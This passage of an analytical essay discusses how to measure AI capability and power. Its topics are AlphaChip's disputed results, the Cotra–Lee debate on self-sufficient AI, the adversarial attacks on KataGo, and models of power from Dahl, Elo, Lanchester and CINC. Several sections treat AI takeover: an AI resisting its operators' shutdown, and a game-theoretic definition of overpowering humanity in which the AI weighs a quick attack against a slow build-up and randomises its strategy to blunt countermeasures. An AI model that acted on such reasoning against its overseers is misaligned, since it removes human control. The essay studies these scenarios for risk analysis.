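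The critics then repeated the study. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have since revised to answer Google's reply, used a model that Google itself had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. They increased the number of programs gathering experience to 256, trained for twice the recommended number of rounds and added designs for 7-nanometre technology. These are the results for one of those designs, a processor with four cores:

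| | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Simulated annealing | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost score that AlphaChip minimises | 0.908 | 0.808 | 1.186 |
| Length of wire | 8.9 m | 7.3 m | 6.5 m |
| Power | 1,569 mW | 1,547 mW | 1,536 mW |
| How late the slowest signal arrives | 201 picoseconds | 120 picoseconds | 89 picoseconds |
| Time to produce | 58 hours | 10 hours | under 12 hours |

Simulated annealing is a decades-old search method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less and less often as it runs. The human's layout has the worst cost score but the best result on every measure of the finished design. AlphaChip had learned to improve the cost score, which ranked these layouts wrongly. In five of six tests on large designs, the human experts also matched or beat AlphaChip on every final measure. In the sixth, the human layout was worse only in area, by less than 0.1 per cent.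 Results on a smaller processor were mixed.

Goldie and colleagues point out that the cost score in the earlier replication correlated positively, though weakly, with most of the final measures, and that the critics calculated these correlations only for layouts with good scores. Restricting the range lowers a correlation, but that does not explain the results above, which compare the finished designs directly.

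Google's evidence includes a 2020 study in which AlphaChip, human experts and two commercial programs each laid out 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing where they came from, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by the human experts. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts for 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive TPU generations. Nature reviewed the paper again after the criticism and published an addendum rather than a correction.

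Both sides could be right about their own comparison. The critics used human layouts made by individuals at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and the University of California, San Diego, who worked on public designs and spent less than 12 hours on each. Google used its own chips to compare AlphaChip with human experts. A program trained on TPU blocks may do well on new TPU blocks but badly on other processors.

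Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are useful, because a poor layout would make an expensive chip worse. But Goldie and colleagues call the layouts "superhuman" without limiting this to Google's chips, and the public tests contradict that broader claim. Outsiders can't determine whether the layouts are superhuman on Google's own chips, because Google has not released the TPU designs. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the argument resumed when Google announced AlphaChip's name in September 2024.

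### From a layout to a working factory

A better layout does not make a chip easier to manufacture in quantity. If a wafer goes through 500 steps and each step ruins one chip in a thousand, about 61 per cent of the chips survive, compared with 95 per cent if each step ruins one in ten thousand. An engineer who sees too many bad chips at the end has to work out which of the 500 steps caused the damage, which may have happened weeks earlier.

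An AI could therefore be far better than people at writing circuit code and laying out circuits but unable to keep a factory running. A self-sustaining population of AI systems would need that ability, and none of the results described so far measure it.

### Self-sufficient AI

At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone in Planned Obsolescence that covers all of AI production. She defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems, together with the machinery that runs and makes them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, up to physical limits, if every human suddenly died. The systems would need to maintain power plants and data centres, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build the robots that do this work. They would also need to find substitutes for scarce materials and might need to protect themselves against geomagnetic storms.

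Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI because it is too easy to water down. One commentator had recently claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, and she thinks phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" mean very different things to different people. She thinks it is clearer to describe an outcome, such as AI surviving without humans. People who disagree about whether AGI exists can still agree that today's AI would not. That outcome also matters to her work on whether AI could take over the world, since AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would not survive either.

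Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be able to run every power plant by operating robots, but if people still did the work and few robots existed, the electricity could fail soon after the people died. Cotra regards this dependence as an advantage because a definition based on ability alone would hide disagreements about how soon AI will be deployed. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their work no more than a couple of years after AI can do it, whereas someone else might expect a much longer delay.

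Self-sufficiency is also more demanding than adequacy in AI production, which requires only some output without humans. Suppose a tenth of the machinery wears out each year and the remaining machines can replace only 60 per cent of the loss. Production is adequate because the machines still produce something, but it is not self-sufficient because the stock of machinery shrinks by 4 per cent a year and halves in about 17 years. Supremacy in AI production, where removing humans would raise output, is well beyond bare self-sufficiency.

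### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, debated this with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. His median estimate is 50 years. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never arriving.

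Lee and Cotra disagree first about robots' bodies. Lee argues that the human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, while robots have trouble picking something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is poor, which she thinks was also the problem with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, noted that robots might also make up for a weaker sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars do by adding radar and laser sensors to their cameras. Lee accepts that many cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

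The number of robots matters as much as their quality. Cotra says factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, assuming none wore out. The total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and 1 billion in the seventeenth. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which this growth would provide in time for her forecast. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, which is consistent with annual doubling. They therefore disagree more about how many robots are necessary and whether a good enough prototype exists than about how fast factories can grow.

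Lee also objects that today's robots break down. A human body can work for decades, but a robot may have to go back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has worn out. He points to Starship's delivery robots, which seemed about to spread everywhere when he visited six years before the debate. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from everywhere, and Lee suspects maintenance and low profit margins were part of the reason.

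Breakdowns are more serious when they take more work to fix. If a robot breaks down after every 150 hours of work and another robot needs 10 hours to repair it, repairs take up about 7 per cent of the robots' time. If each repair takes 150 hours, the robots have no time for anything else. They would also need spare parts such as motors, which someone or something would have to make.

Lee's strongest argument about chip factories is that they depend on tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies could train AI on these tasks because it would be profitable,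 or that AI could become so good at learning that it could work them out by reading and experimenting.

If AI had to learn after the people were gone, slow feedback would be a serious problem. If it needed 20 trials in a row and each took two months, restarting production would take more than three years, however intelligent it was. It could shorten this by running trials in parallel or detecting faults before a wafer was finished. Cotra's forecast largely avoids the problem, because she expects companies to automate their factories while people are still there to teach the AI. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence that AI is far from self-sufficient today than that it will still be far from self-sufficient in ten years.

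Whether companies will go that far depends on profit. Lee doubts that replacing workers would make a chip factory much faster, and he expects machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra answers that the main gain would come from building more factories, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he thinks the shortage may be of experts rather than manual workers.

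Lee also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest, because specialised machines are cheaper than humanoid robots. A factory that had cut its staff from 5,000 to 50 would save only another 1 per cent of the original wage bill by replacing the last 50. This is a good reason to expect AI production with very few people long before production with none. Cotra answers that once general-purpose robots existed for other work, a factory could buy them for these last tasks without paying to develop them.

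Cotra finally argues that AI might not need humanoid robots, because very capable AI could direct laboratory work to produce small, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but he thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop. He compares it to flight, where people have built aircraft that outperform birds in some ways but still cannot build a machine that lands on a branch as efficiently as a bird. The debate gives little basis for estimating the probability of this route, so people whose forecasts rely heavily on it should state its share separately.

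### Finding the threshold

The definition of self-sufficient AI does not list the industries it covers. Collier asked how anyone could separate the chips and energy that AI needs from the rest of the economy. A chip factory needs motors, which need copper, which needs mining equipment, which needs more motors. The AI systems would not need the whole economy, since they could do without farming and clothing. A reasonable rule is to include anything whose absence would eventually stop the machinery, unless the AI could find a substitute. By that rule, one missing material could prevent self-sufficiency, even if stocks of it lasted for years.

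Read literally, the definition would also not be met if AI still needed a single human worker. Cotra is more interested in how many people AI needs, because if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, AI might be able to rely on a small group of coerced people or willing helpers. She suggests a weaker milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee thinks AI could direct people this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but that it would need tens of millions of people because the work is spread around the world. A mine in Chile, for example, needs workers on site.

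Nobody can test whether AI is self-sufficient by removing all humans, and Cotra expects a period in which it is unclear whether the few people still working are necessary. A company could keep people out of one factory for a year, but the factory might rely on spare parts that people had made elsewhere. It might also fail only because the AI had no reason to prepare for their absence. Cotra allows that AI with too few robots might still find a creative way to keep the power on if everyone died. Whether AI is self-sufficient therefore depends partly on how long existing equipment and supplies would last while it built what it lacked.

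Cotra would like someone to map the whole of AI production, recording what people do and what machines do, and then track how many people it needs. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. The count should also record which workers are replaceable, because fifty irreplaceable specialists might be a greater obstacle to self-sufficiency than a thousand labourers whom robots could replace within a month.

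## Why transport capacity is easier to compare than power

We at least know what to count when we ask how many workers AI production depends on, but the capacity to overpower an opponent has no obvious unit. The reasons are easiest to see by comparing it with transport capacity, which does have one.

A horse-drawn cart that moves 1 tonne 30 kilometres a day supplies 30 tonne-kilometres of transport. A lorry that moves 20 tonnes 600 kilometres a day supplies 12,000, as much as 400 carts. Lifeboat's *Kinds of Minds* opens with a remark by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who compared questions about AI to asking about the temperament and gait of a horseless carriage. A haulier can compare the cart and the lorry without answering such questions, because tonne-kilometres measure how much transport a vehicle supplies, whether a horse or an engine powers it.

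The comparison also relies on adding capacities, which works because two carts on an uncrowded road carry twice as much as one. Anyone who doubts the figures can repeat the trip under nearly the same conditions. The lorry also has no opponent who responds to improvements, so the hills stay the same when someone builds a better engine.

The ratio of 400 holds only if the roads are good, there is enough fuel, and the cargo comes in small pieces and isn't urgent. Otherwise, which vehicle is better depends on the job. On a mountain track too narrow for the lorry, one cart is more useful than any number of lorries. The lorry can get medicine to a hospital 300 kilometres away in half a day, while each of the 400 carts would take ten days. The carts can't carry a 20-tonne transformer, but they could visit 400 nearby farms in one day, which the lorry couldn't.

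The comparison takes longer to state because of these limits, but it is still precise. An engineer can specify the road, the fuel supply and the cargo, give a ratio for each combination, and expect the same ratios to hold next year.

### Power to and power over

Political theorists distinguish power to do something from power over someone. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026) cites the philosopher Peter Morriss for the view that power is always a capacity to do things. A lorry has this kind of power even on an empty road. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* calls power over others "distributive power" and quotes the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the chance of people realising their will "even against the resistance of others". Overpowering is a case of power over someone, so it needs an opponent.

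In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, expressed power over someone as a difference between two probabilities:

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the probability that person B does something if person A takes a certain action, and *p*₂ is the probability if A does not. Dahl imagines a student with a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher threatens to fail anyone who hasn't read it, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so the teacher's power in this matter is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. Someone who stands on an American street corner and commands the traffic to keep right has zero power over the drivers, because they would have kept right anyway.

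The same subtraction works for a machine. Suppose an AI tries to stop its operators from switching it off, and this raises its chance of staying on from 10 to 50 per cent, so its power over them in this matter is 0.4. If the operators then install a second switch that the AI cannot reach, trying might raise its chance only to 15 per cent. Its power would fall to 0.05, although nothing about the AI would have changed. A lorry's transport capacity, by contrast, does not fall when the owners of carts learn about it.

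Dahl's measure has no natural way to add up different kinds of power. Dahl can get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thinks no one can say who has more power without first deciding to treat the two cases as comparable. The range of things that A can make others do, the number of people affected and the change in probability do not combine into one scale. Even counting people requires a judgement, since influence over 49 senators is worth more than influence over 49 undergraduates.

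Which of two people has more power can also depend on the subject. Dahl and two colleagues used US Senate votes from 1946 to 1954 to rank 34 senators by how much a measure's chance of passing depended on each senator's position. Senator Green came near the top on foreign policy and near the bottom on tax, while Senator Byrd's rankings were the reverse. Dahl calls one flaw in the analysis the problem of the chameleon. The only record of a senator's position was the final vote, so someone who waited to see which side would win and then joined it would have looked very powerful. An AI adviser that recommended whatever its managers already wanted would look influential for the same reason.

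Resources are a poor measure of power, even when the rules are simple. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* compares Dahl's formula with several rivals, including one based on whose votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a motion needs 51. They can join a coalition in six orders. The largest shareholder supplies the decisive votes in four, and each of the others in one. The shareholder with 49 votes therefore has no more power than the one with a single vote, because either can form a majority with the largest shareholder but they cannot form one together.

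### Ratings from many games

Chess players have a scale that takes opponents into account. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. If players A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, A's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0.

| A's lead in points | A's expected score per game |
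|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

After each game, A's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score and *K* sets how fast ratings move. If *K* is 20 and A leads by 400 points, a win adds about 2 points and a loss takes away about 18.

Ratings need fixed rules so that every result is evidence about the same ability. A chess rating would predict very little about a contest in which players could also bribe the referee, recruit the spectators or cut the lights. Ratings also need many games, because a single result is compatible with almost any difference in rating. Even if A wins 91 of 100 games against B and loses the other nine, the 95 per cent confidence interval for A's expected score runs from about 0.85 to 0.97, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 to 600 points.

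Unlike tonne-kilometres, Elo points can't be added across players. Two carts carry twice as much as one, but the Elo formula does not predict how well two players rated 1,500 would do if they consulted each other.

The formula also assumes that one number per player is enough to predict results. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. If they play each other equally often, all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even contest for every pair, although every result is certain. No other ratings would work, because paper's would have to be higher than rock's, rock's higher than scissors', and scissors' higher than paper's. Mathematicians call such a relation non-transitive.

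### A superhuman program with a blind spot

Such circles can occur even among very strong players, who have few simple weaknesses. One example comes from Go, a game in which players take turns placing stones on a board and capture any of the opponent's stones that they surround completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far above the level of the best professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it.

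Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program, which began with random moves, against fixed copies of KataGo. The program could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it could not inspect the network's internal settings. It first played weak early versions of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, they matched it against a stronger version or let KataGo search further ahead.

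Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

They trained a new attacker against this version, and it found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99 per cent for most of the game and often fell only one move before the capture. The original KataGo lost 97 per cent of its games against the attacker even with 4,096 steps of search per move, which is enough to play much better than any human. It lost 72 per cent of 50 games with 10 million steps per move, which take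 over an hour on good consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo.

KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, but the attacker is a bad Go player that human amateurs can beat, so the results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A score of 97 per cent against KataGo, taken alone, would give the attacker a lead of about 600 Elo points. Humans can also learn the trick. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The player also won after giving the program nine extra stones, a handicap with which a professional would be almost certain to beat anyone.

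KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions in which the trick was under way. This stopped the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 steps of search. But after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of its games against the same version when it used 4,096 steps of search.

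Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this repair and two others. They alternated attack and repair for nine rounds, and they also built a program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the original design had caused the problem. New attackers beat all of them:

| Repair | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
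|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 version | ring | 4,096 | 65 per cent |
| The same version | ring | 65,536 | 27 per cent |
| The same version | two stones given away | 512 | 91 per cent |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 version | larger ring | 65,536 | 56 per cent |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42 per cent |
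| The same program | ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81 per cent |
| The same program | ring, by the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4 per cent |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78 per cent |

The figure of 27 per cent comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project. The repairs made attacks harder, especially when the program searched further ahead, and stopping any one known attacker took few resources. But the programs did not learn the general lesson that a novice can learn from a short explanation. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirmed that the attacks on the last two repairs still relied on rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training may be the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters mistakes that it doesn't also make.

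KataGo has changed since 2024, so these win rates apply to particular versions. In 2026 the professional Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against it with only a two-stone handicap, apparently without using any such trick. Even in ordinary play, KataGo's lead over the best human may be smaller than many people assumed.

The Go attacks are strong evidence that a very high rating does not guarantee victory over an opponent who has prepared specifically for that player. People might therefore find a flaw in an AI that outperformed them on every test. The attacks also show that an attacker can be weak by any general measure and still win, so an AI below human level at many tasks might still defeat people. But the attackers had an unusual advantage, because they could practise against a copy of KataGo that learned nothing between games. Human opponents would notice that they were losing and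 try something else.

### Numbers and quality in battle

Military analysts have tried to put numbers and quality on one scale. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that each side in a gun battle loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If Blue has *B* soldiers and Red has *R*, and each Blue soldier disables *b* enemies per unit of time and each Red soldier *r*, then

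d*B*/d*t* = −*rR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

*b*(*B*₀² − *B*²) = *r*(*R*₀² − *R*²)

where *B*₀ and *R*₀ are the numbers at the start. The sides destroy each other completely when *bB*₀² = *rR*₀². The numbers are squared and the quality is not, so a force with half as many soldiers needs four times the quality to be an even match. This is Lanchester's square law. If 100 Blue soldiers fight 50 Red ones to the end, it predicts these outcomes:

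| Quality of a Red soldier, if Blue's is 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | Blue wins with about 87 soldiers left |
| 2 | Blue wins with about 71 left |
| 3 | Blue wins with 50 left |
| 4 | neither side has anyone left |
| 5 | Red wins with about 22 left |

Even within this model, strength does not add up the way transport capacity does. A united force of 100 is four times as strong as a force of 50. A united Red force of 100 would exactly match Blue's 100 soldiers of equal quality. If the Red soldiers instead arrived in two separate groups of 50, Blue would defeat both groups and have about 71 soldiers left.

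*Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021) sets out the strict assumptions that the square law requires. Everyone on both sides must be in action, aim at particular enemies, know when a target is out of action and quickly find another. If soldiers instead fire into an area without seeing whom they hit, losses also depend on how many targets are there. Numbers then count no more than quality, so a force with half as many soldiers needs only twice the quality to match its opponent. A million AI systems, each half as effective as a human expert, would equal about 707,000 experts under the square law and 500,000 under the other rule. Neither rule would apply if the contest were not a battle of attrition.

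Atkinson and colleagues calculate the effects of other departures from the assumptions. If Blue cannot tell which targets it has already hit, it needs twice the quality to compensate. If Blue can also bring only a third of its force into action at a time and withdraws after losing three quarters of it, it needs about four times Red's quality, or twice Red's numbers, to match Red.

In the Lebanon war of 1982, an Israeli battalion of 30 tanks met about 6 Syrian tanks at the village of Ein-A-Tinna. If the tanks were of equal quality, the square law predicts that the battalion would destroy all the Syrian tanks and lose less than one of its own. But the battalion was on a narrow mountain road with a sharp bend, so only its leading tank could fire. After the Syrians hit three tanks in succession, the Israeli commander retreated. On a different road, the Israelis would probably have won.

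The square law has predicted outcomes poorly when analysts apply it to the total numbers on each side. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, studied 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of the Second World War and found that the ratio of forces did not predict success well. An earlier analyst had found the same for battles from 1618 to 1905. Fain also estimated an exponent that should be 0 under the square law and 1 under the rule for unaimed fire, and got −0.59. Taken literally, this means troops inflict casualties more effectively as they lose men. Fain still thought casualties depended on the size of the forces, but in a more complicated way that varied with the kind of defence. Defenders in fortified positions, for example, inflicted casualties at almost three times the attackers' rate.

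*Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson, 1990) reviewed several historical tests of the law and concluded that it had mostly failed them. The larger army did tend to win in the French wars of 1792 to 1815, so numbers matter to some extent. *How Important are Superior Numbers?* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. In American Civil War battles, the ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of soldiers who effectively took part. Lanchester's equations predict much the same for a short fight, so the mechanism may be roughly right for the soldiers who get into action. But nobody knows before a battle how many soldiers that will be, and the enemy is trying to reduce the number.

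### Indices of national power

For whole countries, the best-known scale is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It has six components:

- total population
- urban population
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- military spending
- number of military personnel

A country's score is the average of its shares of six world totals. If a country has 20 per cent of the world's people, 15 per cent of its city dwellers, 30 per cent of its steel, 10 per cent of its energy use, 8 per cent of its military spending and 13 per cent of its soldiers, its score is 96 divided by 6, or 16 per cent.

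The index has a clear formula and uses public data, but its equal weights are no better justified than those in an average of cognitive abilities. Kitchen argues that resources have no common standard of comparison and that countries cannot easily convert one into another. Steel cannot replace a skilled negotiator, and an aircraft carrier is little help in a dispute over interest rates. The data can also mislead. Military spending rises when a project goes over budget, even if the army gets nothing extra. In 2014 a statistical revision raised Nigeria's measured GDP, another popular index of power, by 89 per cent.

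Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the standard measure of power predicts the outcomes of military disputes between countries. This measure, the capability ratio, is one country's share of both sides' combined capabilities, and it did barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to find a better formula for the same data. Its predictions were an order of magnitude better, which shows that the data contained useful information the ratio did not capture.

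This record is poor partly because the recorded disputes leave out many of the most unequal cases, since a country that knows it would lose will often give in before anyone sends troops. The capability ratio might therefore be better at identifying hopeless contests than these results suggest. But that would not help much with AI, because Carroll and Kenkel's better formula also relies on patterns in past disputes between countries, and humanity has never had a dispute with an AI.

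Weaker countries have sometimes won wars. *Deficiency of Disparity* examines the Russo-Japanese War, the war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine, and argues that CINC scores and GDP don't reliably predict the outcomes of individual conflicts. It attributes the outcomes to doctrine, readiness, geopolitical constraints and the ability to use force far from home. In 1904 Russia had a far larger population and army than Japan, but it had to supply its troops across Siberia. Three selected cases can't establish how often weaker countries win, but they show that a list of resources omits factors that can affect the outcome.

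Kitchen also points out that the United States failed to achieve its goals in Vietnam, yet few people would say it was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s. Kitchen concludes that power is a chance of prevailing, so a single defeat does not disprove it. This is a reasonable account of how people use the word. But whether AI could overpower humanity depends on who would prevail in a particular conflict, and being more powerful in the general sense does not settle that.

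The strength of allies is as hard to add up as resources are. *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size* describes work by Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay, who argue that a coalition's strength is not the sum of its members' capabilities. Each member may hold back and let the others fight, or compete with them for influence. Humanity would be a very large coalition with the same problem, so adding up everyone's soldiers and power stations could greatly overstate how much resistance an AI would meet.

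### Which difficulties belong to the concept

Some of these difficulties are practical. Wars are rare, governments keep much of the relevant data secret, and nobody can replay a conflict repeatedly to see how often each side wins. Better records would help, and Kitchen recommends simulations to explore how an advantage in resources might turn into influence. With enough good evidence, analysts could estimate each side's chance of winning a given conflict much more accurately than they can now.

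Other difficulties come from the concept of power over an opponent and would remain even if someone knew every probability exactly. More games would not remove the circle between KataGo, its attacker and human amateurs, so no single number per player could predict all their results. More data would also not show how to weigh influence over tax against influence over foreign policy, because that depends on what the person asking cares about. And an opponent's response is part of what power over the opponent means, whereas bad weather only disturbs the measurement of a lorry's capacity.

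A claim that an AI could overpower an opponent can still be definite without a universal scale of power, as long as it specifies the opponent, the goal, each side's resources and the time allowed. Suppose an AI would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of a power grid for a month if the operators took a week to notice, but only 20 per cent if they cut its network connection within an hour. The claim that it could overpower the operators is incomplete unless it specifies how they would respond. If the AI's chance were at least 90 per cent whatever they did, the claim would hold without that detail, just as the lorry carries more than the cart on every road both can use.

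## Definitions of AI that could overpower humanity

An AI can overpower humanity from a given starting position, with given resources, if some strategy open to it brings about a stated outcome by a stated time, with at least a stated probability, against humanity's best realistic response. In symbols:

max_*a* min_*h* P(*O* | *a*, *h*, *s*) ≥ *p*

Here *s* is the starting position, including the AI's resources, *a* is one of the AI's strategies, *h* is one of the responses open to people, *O* is the outcome and *p* is the required probability. The minimum means that people choose the response that works best against each strategy, and the maximum means that the AI then chooses the strategy that works best against those responses.

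Suppose an AI runs in one company's data centres and has $10 million. It could attack power and communications networks at once, or spend years buying machines and influence. People have time for only one of two countermeasures. The table gives invented chances, in per cent, that people permanently lose control of their governments and armies within ten years:

| AI's strategy | People do nothing | People shut down the data centres | People block the AI's purchases |
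|---|---|---|---|
| Quick attack | 60 | 5 | 40 |
| Slow build-up | 80 | 50 | 10 |

If people can tell which strategy they face, they can hold the quick attack to 5 per cent and the slow build-up to 10. The AI's best chance is therefore 10 per cent. If the claim requires 50 per cent, this AI can't overpower humanity, but changing any one part of the claim can reverse the verdict:

| Change | AI's best chance | Required | Can it overpower humanity? |
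|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | no |
| People do nothing | 80 | 50 | yes |
| The AI already owns robot factories, so blocking its purchases leaves the slow build-up a 70 per cent chance | 50 | 50 | yes |
| The outcome is only a month-long blackout, which a quick attack causes 60 per cent of the time whatever people do | 60 | 50 | yes |
| The required probability is lower | 10 | 10 | yes |

If the deadline were one year, the slow build-up would not have time to work, and the AI would fail even at 10 per cent.

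The result also depends on whether people can identify the AI's strategy before choosing a countermeasure. If they could not, the AI could choose at random, with an 8 in 15 chance of the quick attack and a 7 in 15 chance of the slow build-up. Its chance of success would then be 26 per cent whichever countermeasure people chose. Better detection would lower that to 10 per cent, even if the AI and the countermeasures stayed the same.

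"Realistic" rules out responses such as everyone on Earth switching off every computer within a minute. The best realistic response may still be much better than what governments would actually do, so an AI that doesn't meet the definition could still win. Anyone worried about the next few years would also need to estimate the AI's chance of winning against the likely response.

A strategy is "open" to an AI only if the AI can find it and carry it out. Anyone who can turn a dial is physically able to enter a safe's combination, but a burglar who doesn't know the combination can't open the safe that way. Similarly, some series of messages might persuade every government to surrender, and any program that produces text could in principle send it, but this strategy is open only to an AI that can work out what the messages should say.

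The definition leaves out what the AI wants. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* also sets aside whether AI systems would seek to disempower people, and considers what would happen if they did. But the probability of success affects whether an AI would try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that classic arguments about AI risk assume AI could take over very easily, in many different ways. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of success would have to consider what it would lose by failing, while one with a 99.9 per cent chance would hardly need to.

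### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", from 2014, is one of the named thresholds closest to the full definition. It means technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Bostrom's term specifies the outcome but not the probability, the deadline or how well people respond.

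Defining AI by whether it could overpower humanity leaves a lot open, as the atomic bomb shows. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and some people think it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Others doubt this, because the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory and army to Germany. The United States never tried, so the two sides can only argue about how the Soviet Union would have responded.

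An AI could also cause a disaster without achieving world domination. For example, it might destroy civilisation in an attack that destroyed the AI too. A weaker term, "major strategic advantage", covers this case by requiring only enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk, such as 10 million deaths. This threshold is well below overpowering humanity, because most of humanity would survive and could still win.

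### Arbital's grades of ability

Instead of asking who would win a struggle for the world, one can grade an AI's skill in a particular domain relative to people. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, from a reference site on AI safety, grades an AI relative to its programmers or operators:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | can do nothing that its operators can't | chess programs in 1966, against a master |
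| Infrahuman | weaker overall, with some surprising moves | chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | wins some contests and loses others | chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | as good as exceptional people | chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | always wins | chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | human advice no longer improves its performance | chess programs around 2016 |
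| Strongly superhuman | far above human level, or wins in ways that shock experts | Go programs, beginning in 2017 |
| Optimal | perfect | draughts programs in 2007 |

An AI does not have to pass through these grades in order. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a perfect program is optimal and efficient but not superhuman. A program that shocks experts with its play but still makes occasional mistakes they can see would be strongly superhuman without being efficient.

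The grade "efficient" helps predict what an AI will notice. If people can see an opportunity in the domain, an efficient AI will see it too, so a safety plan can't rely on the AI overlooking it. But efficiency doesn't guarantee victory. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful opponent, and a chess program that starts without its queen could lose even though no human could suggest a better move.

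"Strongly superhuman" comes closer to describing an AI that could overpower humanity, because under Arbital's definition such an AI may win even from a much worse starting position. The size of the disadvantage is crucial, because an AI might make up for having a tenth of its opponent's money but not for having no connection to the outside world. Both grades apply to one domain at a time, but a struggle for control of the world would involve persuasion, engineering, finance and war.

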